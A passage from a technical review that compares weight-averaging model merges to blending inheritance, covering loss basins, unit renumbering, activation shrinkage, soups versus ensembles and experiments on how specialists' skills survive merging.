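The chance of survival takes one more step. If the item is so rare that even a parent with it would seldom contribute more than one copy to the sample ($np \ll 1$), the chance of getting at least one copy is nearly the same as the expected number of copies. That number is

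$$n \cdot qp \qquad\text{for a random parent, and}\qquad n \cdot \frac{qN \cdot p}{N} = n \cdot qp \qquad\text{for the mean.}$$

Averaging makes the item more likely to be present in the source but reduces its mass there by the same proportion, so having several parents brings no benefit. Gilestro sees this as a revival of Jenkin's objection. It most closely resembles the corrected form of Jenkin's argument, in which the total amount of a trait survives but is spread thinly.

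Gilestro states two limits to the proposition. First, it fails for common items. If a parent that has the item would usually contribute several copies, the item usually survives dilution, and averaging protects the child against learning only from a parent that lacks it. In an invented example with 200 samples and four parents, each with a 25% chance of having the item, averaging raises the chance that an item with a mass of 5% survives from 25% to 65%.

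The second limit, which matters more for merging, is that the proposition concerns a child that learns from averaged outputs, whereas a merge averages weights. Gilestro therefore applies the result to merged models only by analogy. Dilution does carry over exactly, because a weight change found in only one of $N$ parents shrinks to $1/N$ of its size in the merge. How much of a skill remains at that size depends on how neural networks behave, which the inheritance model doesn't cover.

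### The union operator

Gilestro contrasts averaging with a "union" operator, which gives each item the mass it has in the parent that holds it most strongly. An item that one parent has and three lack is passed on at full strength. The table extends the invented example with a rare item of mass 1 in 20,000 and shows the chance that the item reaches the child.

| Source of the child's samples | Rare item | Common item |
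|---|---|---|
| One parent chosen at random | 0.25% | 25% |
| Mean of the four parents | 0.25% | 65% |
| Union of the four parents | 0.68% | 68% |

The figures for the union are slightly too high because the strongest masses add up to more than 100% and have to be scaled down. In Gilestro's simulations, each additional parent raised the share of surviving items at every rarity tested.

The gain depends on how different the parents are. If they are alike, an item missing from one is probably missing from the others too. With a correlation $\rho$ between the parents' holdings, the chance that at least one of them has the item is

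$$\rho q + (1-\rho)\left(1-(1-q)^N\right).$$

In the example this is 68% for independent parents, 47% at $\rho = 0.5$, and 25% for identical parents, the same as with one parent. Models fine-tuned from the same base on similar data are likely to be closer to identical than to independent.

The union also needs a verifier to determine which parent's version of an item to keep. Without one, a rule that always kept the strongest version would preserve each parent's errors and bad habits along with its skills. In practice, the nearest thing to a union is routing, which keeps the specialists separate and sends each question to the one trained for it. TIES can also keep one parent's change undiluted, but it selects changes by size without checking whether they are improvements.

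### What blending predicts for merged models

If merging by plain averaging works like blending inheritance, five things should be true of the merged models' behaviour.

1. **Midparent scores.** A merged model should score at the mean of its parents on any trait, weighted by their shares. As the shares change, the score should move in a straight line from one parent's score to the other's. A jump or a plateau would count against blending even if the model made with equal shares happened to land in the middle.

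2. **Shrinking variety.** Merges of $N$ randomly chosen models should have $1/N$ of the variance of the models they came from. Repeated merging should make a family uniform unless fine-tuning keeps adding differences, in which case the variance should settle at $NM/(N-1)$. Testing this takes many merges, for the reason that Charlesworth and Edwards give.

3. **Dilution of private traits.** If one of four parents refuses 80% of a certain kind of request and the others refuse none, the merged model should refuse 20%. If that model is then merged with three others that never refuse, the result should refuse 5%.

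4. **Nothing beyond the parents.** A mean can't lie outside the range of the numbers it is made from, so no merged model should be better than its best parent or worse than its worst one. Small differences need care. Test scores are noisy, and a developer who tries a hundred merges and reports the best one will probably find it above both parents by chance.

5. **No return of lost traits.** When merged models with a diluted trait are merged with each other, the trait should stay diluted. If two models that each refuse 20% of requests produced one that refuses 80%, the averaged weights must still have contained the trait in a hidden form. The absence of such a return proves much less. Even in Mendelian crosses, a parental type that depends on ten genes reappears in only about one in a million of the second generation.

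## Theory from neural networks: when averaged weights give averaged behaviour

The blending theory's predictions hold only if the network with averaged weights works and its outputs are close to the average of its parents' outputs. Models fine-tuned from one base model often meet both conditions. Even then, averaged outputs do not always mean averaged behaviour.

### Loss basins

Training lowers a network's loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are on the training examples. Every setting of the weights has a loss, so researchers picture the settings as places in a landscape, with loss as height and training as movement downhill. The average of two models lies halfway along the straight line between them, and unequal merging coefficients give other points on that line. A merge works if the loss stays low along the line, and a region where the loss stays low along such lines is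 called a loss basin.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured the highest point on the line. If $E$ is a network's error rate, the barrier between two networks is

$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le1} E\big(\alpha\theta_1+(1-\alpha)\theta_2\big)\;-\;\tfrac12\big(E(\theta_1)+E(\theta_2)\big).$$

For each of several networks, researchers made two copies with the same random starting weights, trained both on the same images in different random orders, and tested 30 points on the line between the two sets of trained weights. They counted the copies as connected if the error barrier along this line was below 2 percentage points. Both copies learned the task, but for all except the smallest network, the error between them rose to the level of random guessing.

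Frankle and colleagues then trained a single network for a while before copying it. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the barrier disappeared if the copies shared the first 1.5% of training in one network and the first 3% in another. The two networks they tested on ImageNet needed 20% and 16%. Because copies that separate late also have less time to drift apart, they repeated the CIFAR-10 test with the full number of training steps after the split. The barriers came out the same, so the shared early training made the copies averageable and the length of their separate training mattered little.

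Models fine-tuned from the same network share a long training history. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, took a network trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it twice on each of several new kinds of image, including chest X-rays, photographs and quick drawings. They generally found no barrier between the two fine-tuned networks, and some points on the line between them did slightly better than either network. Pairs of networks trained on the same tasks from random weights had clear barriers between them, even when both started from identical weights.

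Song and Zheng give a bound that explains part of the difference. If the loss surface never curves more sharply than some constant $L$, then

$$\mathcal L(\theta_{\text{avg}})-\tfrac12\big(\mathcal L(\theta_1)+\mathcal L(\theta_2)\big)\;\le\;\frac L8\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2.$$

The left side is the loss added by averaging, and the bound on it grows with the square of the distance between the parents. In the experiment with photographs, the two fine-tuned networks were 193 units apart and the two trained from scratch were 815 apart. With the same $L$, the bound is about 18 times tighter for the fine-tuned pair. Distance doesn't fully explain the results, however, because on the X-rays the distances were 200 and 255, which makes the bound only 1.6 times tighter, yet only the networks trained from scratch had a barrier between them.

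Models fine-tuned from the same base don't always end up in the same basin. Wortsman and colleagues found barriers between models fine-tuned from one base with high learning rates, which move the weights far. They also fine-tuned the language model BERT-large 32 times to tell positive from negative film reviews, choosing each learning rate at random from a thousandfold range. The best model got 92.2% right, while the uniform soup of all 32 got 50.8%, about chance. They suggested that the broad range of settings could be the reason.

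### Renumbered units

A neural network's hidden units, which do the calculations between its input and its output, have no natural order. If two units in a layer swap places, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes exactly what it did before. But the weights are now in a different order, and averaging pairs weights by position.

Averaging the weights of two networks that compute the same function can produce a network that does not compute it. For example, a small network with inputs $a$ and $b$ and two hidden units can compute $a-b$ by copying $a$ into the first unit and $b$ into the second, then outputting the first minus the second. Another network can compute $a-b$ by copying $b$ into the first unit and $a$ into the second, then outputting the second minus the first. In the average of the two networks, both hidden units compute $(a+b)/2$. The outgoing weights,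 $(1,-1)$ in one parent and $(-1,1)$ in the other, average to $(0,0)$, so the merged network outputs zero for every input.

According to *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022), ResNet-50, a common image network, has about $10^{55109}$ possible renumberings, so two training runs from scratch almost never arrive at the same one.

Ainsworth and colleagues renumber the units of one network before averaging. One of their methods pairs the units that respond most alike to the same inputs. Another compares only the weights and takes seconds. Renumbering doesn't change what the network computes, so any improvement in the average comes from the better match. Between wide networks trained on CIFAR-10, the loss barrier fell to zero. On ImageNet it fell by 67%, and narrow networks still had barriers. They concluded that renumbering is a necessary part of the explanation but not all of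 it.

Matching more than two unrelated networks is harder. *Git Re-Basin* matches each model in turn to the mean of the others, but *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that the mean of unmatched networks need not lie in any basin, so it may not be a useful target. It proposes instead merging the models in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, and so on.

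Models that share a base model can be averaged without renumbering, but sharing only a design is not enough. In *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025), no average of image models fine-tuned from different pre-trained networks exceeded 1% accuracy, about the rate of random guessing.

### Shrinking activations

Even well-matched networks can average badly. A unit's activation is the number it produces for a given input. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, found that activations in averaged networks vary too little from one input to the next. Suppose two matched units have activations $X_1$ and $X_2$ with the same variance and with correlation $r$. In the first layer, the averaged unit computes exactly their mean, whose variance is

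$$\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{X_1+X_2}{2}\right)=\frac{1+r}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(X_1).$$

Fisher used the same formula for the offspring of two correlated mates under blending inheritance. For matched units in separately trained networks, $r$ was typically about 0.4, so averaging removes 30% of the variance. The calculation is exact only for the first layer, but Jordan and colleagues expected the loss to compound in later layers, and their measurements agreed. In the last layers of an averaged 35-layer network, the variance was almost zero, so the output was nearly the same for every input.

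Their repair rescales and shifts each unit's activations so that their mean and spread match the average of the parents' values. On ImageNet this cut the barrier between two matched ResNet-50 networks from 76% to 20%. Most of the damage left after matching therefore came from weakened signals, and the averaged weights still held much of what the parents had learned.

Units that started from the same base model should be much more strongly correlated, so averaging weakens them less. Neyshabur and colleagues compared what corresponding layers compute, using a similarity score where 1 means the same up to simple transformations. Two networks fine-tuned on the X-rays scored 0.82 in an early block of layers and 0.16 in the last one. Two trained from scratch scored 0.01 and 0.04. The similarity inherited from the base model is strongest near the input and weaker in the last layers, which specialise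 most in the new task.

### The first-order argument

For parents close to their base model, calculus gives a reason to expect averaged outputs. Let $f(\theta)$ be one of the network's logits for a fixed input. A logit is the raw score that the network gives to a possible answer before it turns the scores into probabilities. If $\tau$ is a parent's task vector, the logit expands around the base model $\theta_0$ as

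$$f(\theta_0+\tau)=f(\theta_0)+\tau\cdot\nabla f(\theta_0)+\tfrac12\,\tau^{\top}\nabla^2\! f(\theta_0)\,\tau+\dots$$

The gradient $\nabla f$ lists how much the logit rises per unit of change in each weight. As long as the task vectors are small, the first two terms dominate, and for $K$ parents

$$f\Big(\theta_0+\frac1K\sum_i\tau_i\Big)\;\approx\;f(\theta_0)+\frac1K\sum_i\tau_i\cdot\nabla f(\theta_0)\;\approx\;\frac1K\sum_i f(\theta_0+\tau_i).$$

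The left side is the merged model's logit, and the right side is the mean of the parents' logits. To a first approximation, averaging the weights gives the same result as running all the parents and averaging their logits.

The third term of the expansion, the curvature term, spoils the match. The matrix $\nabla^2 f$ describes how the effect of changing one weight depends on the values of the others. Wortsman and colleagues derived the resulting gap for two parents. With equal shares and $\delta=\theta_2-\theta_1$, it is

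$$\text{mean of the parents' logits}-\text{merged logit}\;\approx\;\tfrac18\,\delta^{\top}\nabla^2\! f\,\delta.$$

The toy network from the start, which multiplies its input by two weights in turn, illustrates this term. The parents had weights (1, 3) and (3, 1), so $\delta=(2,-2)$. For an input of 1, the output is the product of the two weights, so $\nabla^2 f$ has zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere, and $\delta^{\top}\nabla^2 f\,\delta=-8$. The predicted gap is −1, which exactly matches the actual gap, since the parents triple their input and the merged model quadruples it.

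The gap is quadratic in $\delta$, so halving the distance between the parents cuts it to about a quarter. *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) states the first-order match as a lemma for models that are close in weight space, and *Understanding the Role of Functional Diversity in Weight-Ensembling* (2024) stresses that the approximation worsens quadratically outside that neighbourhood. *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2022) connects the absence of barriers to the theory of "lazy training", in which the weights move so little that the network stays close to its first-order expansion.

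### Averaged weights against averaged logits

Researchers can test the approximation by comparing a soup with an ensemble of the same models. For two parents, Wortsman and colleagues estimated the difference in loss as

$$\mathcal L^{\text{soup}}_\alpha-\mathcal L^{\text{ens}}_\alpha\;\approx\;\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\left(-\frac{d^2}{d\alpha^2}\mathcal L^{\text{soup}}_\alpha+\beta^2\,\mathbb E_x\,\mathrm{Var}_Y\big[\Delta f_Y(x)\big]\right).$$

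A negative value means the soup is better. The first term in the brackets is negative, which favours the soup, when the loss along the line between the parents curves upwards, as in a valley. The second term measures how much the difference between the parents' logits varies across the answers $Y$ to which the soup gives substantial probability. The factor $\beta$ scales the logits so that confidence matches accuracy. This second term always favours the ensemble, but it is small when the parents are alike or when the soup puts almost all its probability on one answer.

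They checked the formula on 21 pairs of CLIP models. Its predictions correlated strongly with the true differences once they left out the models trained with the highest learning rate. Those models lie far from the base model, where the approximation should fail. In the larger experiment with 72 models, the ensemble reached 81.19% accuracy on ImageNet and the uniform soup 79.97%. On five test sets with unusual or altered images, the soup did better, averaging 51.45% to the ensemble's 50.77%.

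Soups and ensembles also differ in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. An ensemble of 20 models that differed only in their random seed improved this match, but a soup of the same models did not. So even when the models are closely related, a soup can match an ensemble's accuracy without matching all of its behaviour.

### Shared and private changes

The first-order argument allows a simple account of which changes survive a merge. Split each parent's task vector into a part $s$ that all parents share and a private part $p_i$:

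$$\tau_i=s+p_i,\qquad \frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K\tau_i=s+\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K p_i.$$

The shared part passes through the average at full strength. To see what happens to the rest, suppose that the private parts all have length $\ell$ and point in unrelated directions. In a space with millions of dimensions, unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, so by Pythagoras the sum of the private parts has length $\sqrt K\,\ell$. Dividing by $K$ gives

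$$\left\lVert\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K p_i\right\rVert\approx\frac{\ell}{\sqrt K}.$$

With 16 parents, the merged model's private part is a quarter as long as a single parent's. Each parent's contribution to it shrinks to a sixteenth, which is the dilution described earlier, but the total shrinks less because it is the sum of 16 such contributions.

*Model Stock* (2024) gives geometric evidence that averaging many parents cancels their individual errors, using models fine-tuned on the same task with different random seeds. The models all lay at almost the same distance from the average of 50 of them, as if on a thin shell, with a standard deviation below 0.1% of the mean distance. Averaging more models moved the result closer to this centre and raised its accuracy. Even randomly drawn weights did about as well as fine-tuned ones if they were close enough to the centre, so the differences between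 runs were mostly noise.

When parents learned different tasks, their private parts also contain their particular skills, and the average shrinks those too. It can't tell a skill from an error. Errors that all parents share survive as well. *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* expresses this through the variance of the predictions. If each of $M$ models has variance $v$ and any two have covariance $c$, the average has variance

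$$\frac vM+\frac{M-1}{M}\,c.$$

With $v=1$ and $c=0.3$, averaging ten models reduces the variance to 0.37, and adding more can't bring it below 0.3. Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that every parent has in the same direction, because that bias isn't part of the variance. Ainsworth and colleagues asked in their ethics statement whether merged models inherit their parents' biases. This suggests that they keep biases that came from the base model or from training data the parents shared. A false shortcut that only one parent learned, such as those Zaman and colleagues planted, should fade.

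### When averaging acts like a vote

How far a trait fades also depends on how logits become answers. Consider a yes/no habit, such as opening every reply with a greeting. A logit $z$ gives a probability of

$$\sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The following numbers are an invented illustration, and they assume that the merged model's logit is exactly the mean of its parents' logits. Let the logit be +6 in parents that have the habit, which makes them greet 99.8% of the time, and −6 in parents that lack it, which makes them greet 0.2% of the time. If one parent in four has the habit, the merged logit is

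$$\frac{6-6-6-6}{4}=-3,$$

and the merged model greets in about 5% of its replies.

| Parents with the habit | Merged logit | Rate in the merged model | Mean of the parents' rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | −6 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 of 4 | −3 | 5% | 25% |
| 2 of 4 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 of 4 | +3 | 95% | 75% |
| 4 of 4 | +6 | 99.8% | 99.8% |

The merged model acts like a majority vote. It nearly drops a habit that a minority of its parents have and nearly always shows one that a majority have, whereas blending predicts the last column. Its weights and logits are exact averages of its parents', but the S-shaped curve that turns logits into rates makes its behaviour depart from blending. An ensemble that averaged its members' probabilities would greet 25% of the time, but one that averaged their logits would behave like the merged model.

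Two equally common options produce a tie. A tie between greetings is harmless, but if the parents follow conflicting conventions, such as different formats for the same answer, a mixture may be useless.

More confident parents also have more influence on the merged model. If the three parents without the habit had logits of −1 instead of −6, each would greet 27% of the time. The merged logit would then be $(6-1-1-1)/4=0.75$, and the merged model would greet 68% of the time, although three of its four parents usually don't.

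With two parents, the merging coefficient takes the place of the number of votes. If the parent with the habit has a share of $\alpha$, the merged logit is $12\alpha-6$, and the rate climbs from 8% at a share of 0.3 to 92% at 0.7. If the parents' logits are +60 and −60, almost the whole climb occurs between shares of 0.45 and 0.55. The abrupt switch near 0.504 in the merges of DeepSeek's models has this shape. The same mechanism could also make the total score on a reasoning test rise gradually, if the merged model's answer to each question switches abruptly but at a different share.

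A habit that averaging has suppressed still affects later merges. The merged model with a logit of −3 rarely greets, but its logit is closer to zero than that of a model that never had the habit, which is −6. If a developer averages the merged model with another greeter at +6, the new model has a logit of 1.5 and greets 82% of the time. Averaging the model at −6 with the same greeter gives only 50%. The difference would have been hard to see in the first merged model's behaviour.

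One recent experiment fits this picture. Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Will it Merge?*, collected multiple-choice questions that a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, got wrong, and trained a separate LoRA adapter on text about each one. In 639 cases the adapter corrected the answer. They then merged each adapter repeatedly with random selections of the others. The correction survived most often when the base model had already given the right answer almost as much probability as the most probable wrong one.

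The linear assumption gives a reason, which another example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a positive logit means that the model prefers the right answer, and we merge four adapters, three of which don't affect the question. If the base model's logit is −0.5 and the fourth adapter raises it to +6, the merge keeps a quarter of the rise and ends at about +1.1, so the correction survives. If the base model's logit is −6 and the adapter also raises it to +6, the merge ends at −3 and the correction is lost, even though the adapter made a bigger change. Consistent with this, the size of an adapter's weight changes hardly predicted whether its corrections survived, with correlations of about 0.1. Most of these merges used KNOTS, a method designed for LoRA adapters, rather than a plain average, but Rahamim and colleagues found mostly the same patterns with other methods.

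## Experiments on skills: merged models against their parents

Skills are the easiest traits to score, so most experiments on merging compare a merged model's accuracy with that of its parents. In theory, averaging parents trained for the same task should improve accuracy by cancelling some of their separate errors, while averaging specialists should weaken the skills that only one of them has. Experiments mostly support this, except that a skill rarely weakens in proportion to how much averaging shrinks the weight changes that produced it.

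### Parents trained for the same task

The 72 CLIP models in the soups of Wortsman and colleagues all learned to classify ImageNet photographs. The researchers tested them on ImageNet and on five other image sets, including sketches, artworks and photographs of objects in unusual positions. These five sets involve distribution shift, meaning their images come from a different source than the training images.

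| Model | ImageNet | Mean of the five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model on ImageNet | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Second-best single model | 79.89% | 43.87% |
| Uniform soup of all 72 | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Greedy soup | 81.03% | 50.75% |

On ImageNet, the uniform soup did worse than its best parent but better than the other 71. Since the second-best parent scored 79.89%, the midparent value can't have been above 79.90%, and it was probably a good deal lower. The greedy soup kept five models and beat the best parent by 0.65 points. Those five can't have averaged more than 79.99%, so the soup beat its midparent value by more than a point.

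On the shifted sets, the uniform soup beat the parent with the highest ImageNet score by 3.6 points. Another parent may have done better on those images, but the two test results still show that a soup can gain far more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones.

A soup that averaged 14 of 58 fine-tuned copies of ViT-G, a much larger image model, scored 90.94% on ImageNet. The best single model scored 90.78%, but the researchers had to use the test results to identify it. The model they would have chosen using held-back images, as a developer would, scored 90.72%. The soup's advantage over that model was statistically significant on every test set except one.

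Merged models also gained more when their parents had moved in different directions from the base model. Wortsman and colleagues measured the angle between the task vectors of pairs of models and found that the average tended to exceed the midparent value by more when the angle was larger. This fits the theory that averaging cancels only the errors that the parents don't share. Training the parents with different random seeds, learning rates or alterations of the training images produced larger angles. In most of the series they tried, the average of two models from opposite ends of a range of settings beat the best single model in that range.

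The gains were smaller for text. With 32 fine-tuned BERT models per task, the greedy soup matched the best single model on two of four tests and beat it by 0.5 and 0.7 points on the other two.

### Adding and subtracting specialists' skills

Merging specialists is a harder test, because only one parent has each skill. In the best-known early experiment, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight tasks, including car models, textures, satellite images, traffic signs and handwritten digits, and then added up the task vectors. They divided the merged model's accuracy on each task by the specialist's accuracy, so 100% means that the merged model matches the specialist. Merges of two specialists averaged 98.9%, and the best merge of all eight averaged 91.2%.

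*Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) tested the same method again as a baseline for its own. The merged models kept 77% with two smaller CLIP models, 90% with the largest, and between 85% and 91% with three sizes of the language model T5. The result depends a good deal on the base model.

Ilharco and colleagues also tried to improve specialist models by adding task vectors from other people's models. They took T5 models fine-tuned on four text tasks, searched 427 compatible models on the public repository Hugging Face, and added the best task vector for each task. The average score rose from 78.1 to 78.6, a small gain for such a wide search.

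Subtracting a task vector removed skills quite selectively. Before any fine-tuning, the largest CLIP model had an average accuracy of 64.8% on the eight tasks. Subtracting a task's vector lowered accuracy on that task to 19.0% on average, but lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 75.5% to 72.9%. Subtracting a random vector of the same size in each layer left 60.9% accuracy on the target tasks, so the direction of the change mattered, not just its size. Song and Zheng warn that subtracting too large a multiple can damage a model's general abilities.

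### Retention and the midparent value

The share of a specialist's score that survives merging, often called retention, compares the merged model with the best parent for each task. The midparent value also counts the parents that never learned the task, so it is usually much lower than the best parent's score. A merged model can therefore lose a fifth of a specialist's accuracy and still score above the midparent value.

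Few papers report how well each specialist does on the other specialists' tasks. The base model's score is a rough substitute, on the assumption that training for one task neither helps nor hurts the others. For the largest CLIP model, the base scored 64.8% and the specialists averaged 94.0% on their own tasks. With eight parents, the estimated midparent value is

$$\frac{94.0+7\times 64.8}{8}\approx 68.5\%.$$

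The merged model reached 86.1% in the 2025 measurement, far above that estimate. This shows that one set of weights can hold the skills together, but it is weak evidence about blending because task arithmetic isn't a plain average.

*Orthogonal Model Merging* (2026) provides data for the same estimate on a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, with specialists in mathematics, programming and science questions. The table shows its task arithmetic results next to the estimated midparent values.

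| Test | Base model | Specialist | Two parents: midparent / merged | Three parents: midparent / merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 17.8% | 19.0% | 18.4% / 23.6% | 18.2% / 25.0% |
| Programming | 21.5% | 38.5% | 30.0% / 43.7% | 27.2% / 36.5% |
| Science | 6.1% | 26.8% | not included | 13.0% / 17.9% |

All five merged scores are above the estimated midparent value. With two parents, the merged model beat both specialists on their own tests. Adding the science specialist lowered the programming score by 7 points, and the new merged model scored only two-thirds as high as that specialist in science. The mathematics score kept improving, perhaps because the mathematics specialist had learned little and the other two parents' training helped.

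The scores are noisy. The programming test has 164 problems, so the merged model's 5-point lead over the programming specialist amounts to about eight problems.

### Eight specialists in one average

Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, merged more specialists and included plain averages. They fine-tuned eight base models on eight tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests, and merged the eight specialists from each base model using five recipes. With plain averaging, the merged models lost between 14% and 29% of the specialists' accuracy on average, depending on the base model. The table shows the results on each skill for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights.

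| Task | Specialist | Plain average of eight | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews (SST-2) | 96.0% | 94.5% | 98% |
| Whether one text follows from another (RTE) | 89.9% | 88.1% | 98% |
| Whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) | 86.1% | 82.5% | 96% |
| Whether one text follows from, contradicts or is neutral to another (MNLI) | 90.8% | 86.1% | 95% |
| Whether a passage answers a question (QNLI) | 95.3% | 88.3% | 93% |
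| Whether two sentences mean the same (MRPC) | 88.0% | 74.0% | 84% |
| Whether two questions mean the same (QQP) | 88.0% | 63.2% | 72% |
| What a pronoun refers to (WNLI) | 78.9% | 19.7% | 25% |

The average loss of 17.4% is not typical of any of these skills. Five lost less than 8%, although the merged model received only an eighth of each specialist's weight change, and the pronoun task accounts for more than half of the total loss. Judging film reviews and recognising what follows from a text are common skills that the base model and some of the other parents probably had to some degree, so dilution did them little harm.

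The two worst results look like different kinds of failure. On the test with paired questions, all five recipes scored exactly 63.2%, which suggests that the merged models gave the same answer almost every time. The pronoun test has two possible answers, so a model that had merely lost the skill would score about 50%. The merged model scored 19.7%, so it was systematically choosing the wrong answer. Simple dilution wouldn't explain this, but it could happen if the other specialists' weights pushed the model toward an opposite way of answering. The test has only 71 questions, but the average of the 14-billion-weight models did even worse on it, at 12.7%.

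More complex merging methods didn't prevent these failures. On the same 7-billion-weight model, TIES lost 26% on average and DARE lost 63%. Cao and colleagues also merged 25 random groups of eight LoRA adapters from a public collection built on another base model, Mistral-7B. Only one group stayed within 10% of its parents' performance, and in two-thirds of the groups the worst-affected task lost more than 30%.

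Studies disagree on whether larger base models help. In one study, the average loss under plain averaging rose with size, from 13.7% to 17.4% to 19.0% for Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights. He, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *MergeBench*, found that merging worked better on stronger base models. They trained specialists in following instructions, mathematics, languages, programming and safety from eight versions of the Llama and Gemma models, with between 2 and 9 billion weights, and compared eight recipes. The two studies' tasks differ too much to tell whether size or subject explains the disagreement.

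### General ability rises with more parents

Retention measures what each parent had alone. General tests, which every parent can attempt, show the opposite trend as the number of parents grows.

Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, took four base models and twelve public fine-tunings of each. The fine-tunings had varied purposes, some of which overlapped or conflicted. The researchers merged random selections of two to twelve models and scored the merged models on 16 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They explain that their version of task arithmetic effectively averages the task vectors, so testing it comes close to testing plain averaging.

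The individual fine-tuned models scored 1.11 points below their base model on average, and only a quarter of them beat it. That average is the midparent value, and under blending, merges would score the same however many parents they had. Instead, the merged models scored 0.02 points below the base with two parents, 0.50 above with four and 1.02 above with twelve. The twelve-parent merges beat their midparent value by about two points. Fine-tuning had apparently damaged each model's general abilities differently, and averaging removed much of the damage.

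Hitit and colleagues also report that merges of four or more models beat the best single parent for three of the four base models. That comparison may be unreliable, because their table shows 75% of the individual fine-tunings of one Qwen model beating the supposed best of them, which is impossible if the reference is the best.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, tested the same trend on a larger scale. They trained nine specialists, five in branches of mathematics, three in sciences and one in programming, from each of several Qwen2.5 models, and built 10,866 merged models with four recipes. They measured cross-entropy, a loss that falls as a model gives more probability to the correct text. For base models with $N$ weights, the average loss of merges with $k$ parents followed

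$$\mathbb E[L\mid N,k]=L_\infty(N)+\frac{A(N)}{k+b}.$$

The first term is a floor that more parents can't lower, and the second shrinks with each parent added. $A(N)$ sets the size of the possible gain, and $b$ is a small correction. Most of the improvement came from roughly the first five parents, and larger base models had lower floors.

At $k=1$ the formula gives the average loss of the single specialists, which is the midparent value for a randomly chosen merge. The loss falls as $k$ increases, so the merged models did better than blending predicts. Wang and colleagues explain this with the arithmetic that Fisher applied to blending inheritance: averaging reduces the variance of the weight changes, and when the loss curves upwards around the average, less variance means lower loss. So blending the weights leads to a gain in skill that blending the skill itself would rule out.

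They also found that merges with the same number of parents became more alike as that number rose. Blending would also produce this pattern, but part of the effect comes from the experiment's design. Any two selections of eight specialists out of nine share at least seven parents, so the merged models would resemble each other under almost any merging method.

Their loss is averaged over many texts, so it doesn't show whether the algebra specialist's particular skill survived. All nine specialists also learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, so they probably shared much of its way of working through a problem, which averaging would preserve.

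The natural alternative to merging specialists is to train one model on all their data. He and colleagues found that this gave better results than merging on the specialists' own tasks when the tasks didn't conflict and had similar amounts of data. *Merge to Mix* (Tao, Vinken and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches for many mixtures of training sets, with both image and language models. The score of a plain average of specialists correlated strongly with the score of a single model trained on the same mixture, so a developer can use quick averages to decide which data to mix, even if the averages score lower than the trained models.

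### Which skills survive

Rahamim and colleagues asked why some skills survive merging better than others. They studied the adapters that each corrected one wrong answer, along with 81 adapters trained on whole tasks. They scored each adapter's mergeability as its average success on its own question or task over repeated merges with random partners, 50 at a time in the main single-answer experiment.

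Some corrections survived nearly every merge and others almost none, which suggests that survival wasn't a matter of luck. All 81 task adapters had reached at least 99% accuracy before merging, so their skill beforehand can't explain the differences afterwards. As with the single answers, the adapters that survived best were for tasks on which the base model was already fairly accurate.

In a comparison of merging recipes on a Qwen model, plain averaging came closest to all-or-nothing results on single questions. It produced the most corrections that survived every merge, although TIES and KNOTS did better overall. Averaging weights can therefore give a result on a single question that looks more like a trait inherited whole or not at all than a blend of the parents.

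To improve the average, Rahamim and colleagues gave more weight to adapters for tasks that the base model did badly. In a trial with four tasks, the two weak tasks kept more of their accuracy and the two strong ones lost little or nothing. Four tasks are too few to establish the method, but the logic is sound, since equal weights don't account for how much each task needs its adapter.

Cao and colleagues offer a different explanation. They found that losses were strongly related to how incompatible the tasks' internal representations were, meaning the patterns of activity that the specialists' inputs produced inside the network. If two specialists need patterns a distance $\Delta$ apart, any single pattern the merged model uses is at least $\Delta/2$ away from one of them. Conflicts between the weight changes, such as opposite signs, hardly predicted the losses. This casts some doubt on the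 rationale for TIES, which was designed to resolve those conflicts.

The two explanations differ on how much a skill's partners matter. Cao and colleagues attribute a skill's failure to what it is merged with. Rahamim and colleagues merged corrections that always survived with groups of fragile or robust adapters, and found that they did about equally well in both. They concluded that mergeability depends mainly on the adapter itself. But they tested only the most robust corrections, and fragile ones may depend more on their partners. The GLUE experiment can't settle the question either, because every merge contained the same eight tasks. The results would look the same whether the pronoun specialist merges badly with anything or only with these seven.

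### Accuracy between the parents, encoded grammar above them

Sigrist and Waldis (2025), in *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, examined both the answers and the internals of merged models. They used five methods to merge Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, with a sibling adapted to either mathematics or programming. They then tested the merged models on reasoning, science and general knowledge.

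The merged models mostly scored between their parents. The main exception was a set of hard competition mathematics problems, on which they scored below that range. SLERP did best, followed by plain averaging and task arithmetic, while TIES and DARE combined with TIES often scored below both parents. This pattern is the closest to blending so far, but it doesn't separate blending from dominance, because a score between the parents may be near the midparent value or near one parent.

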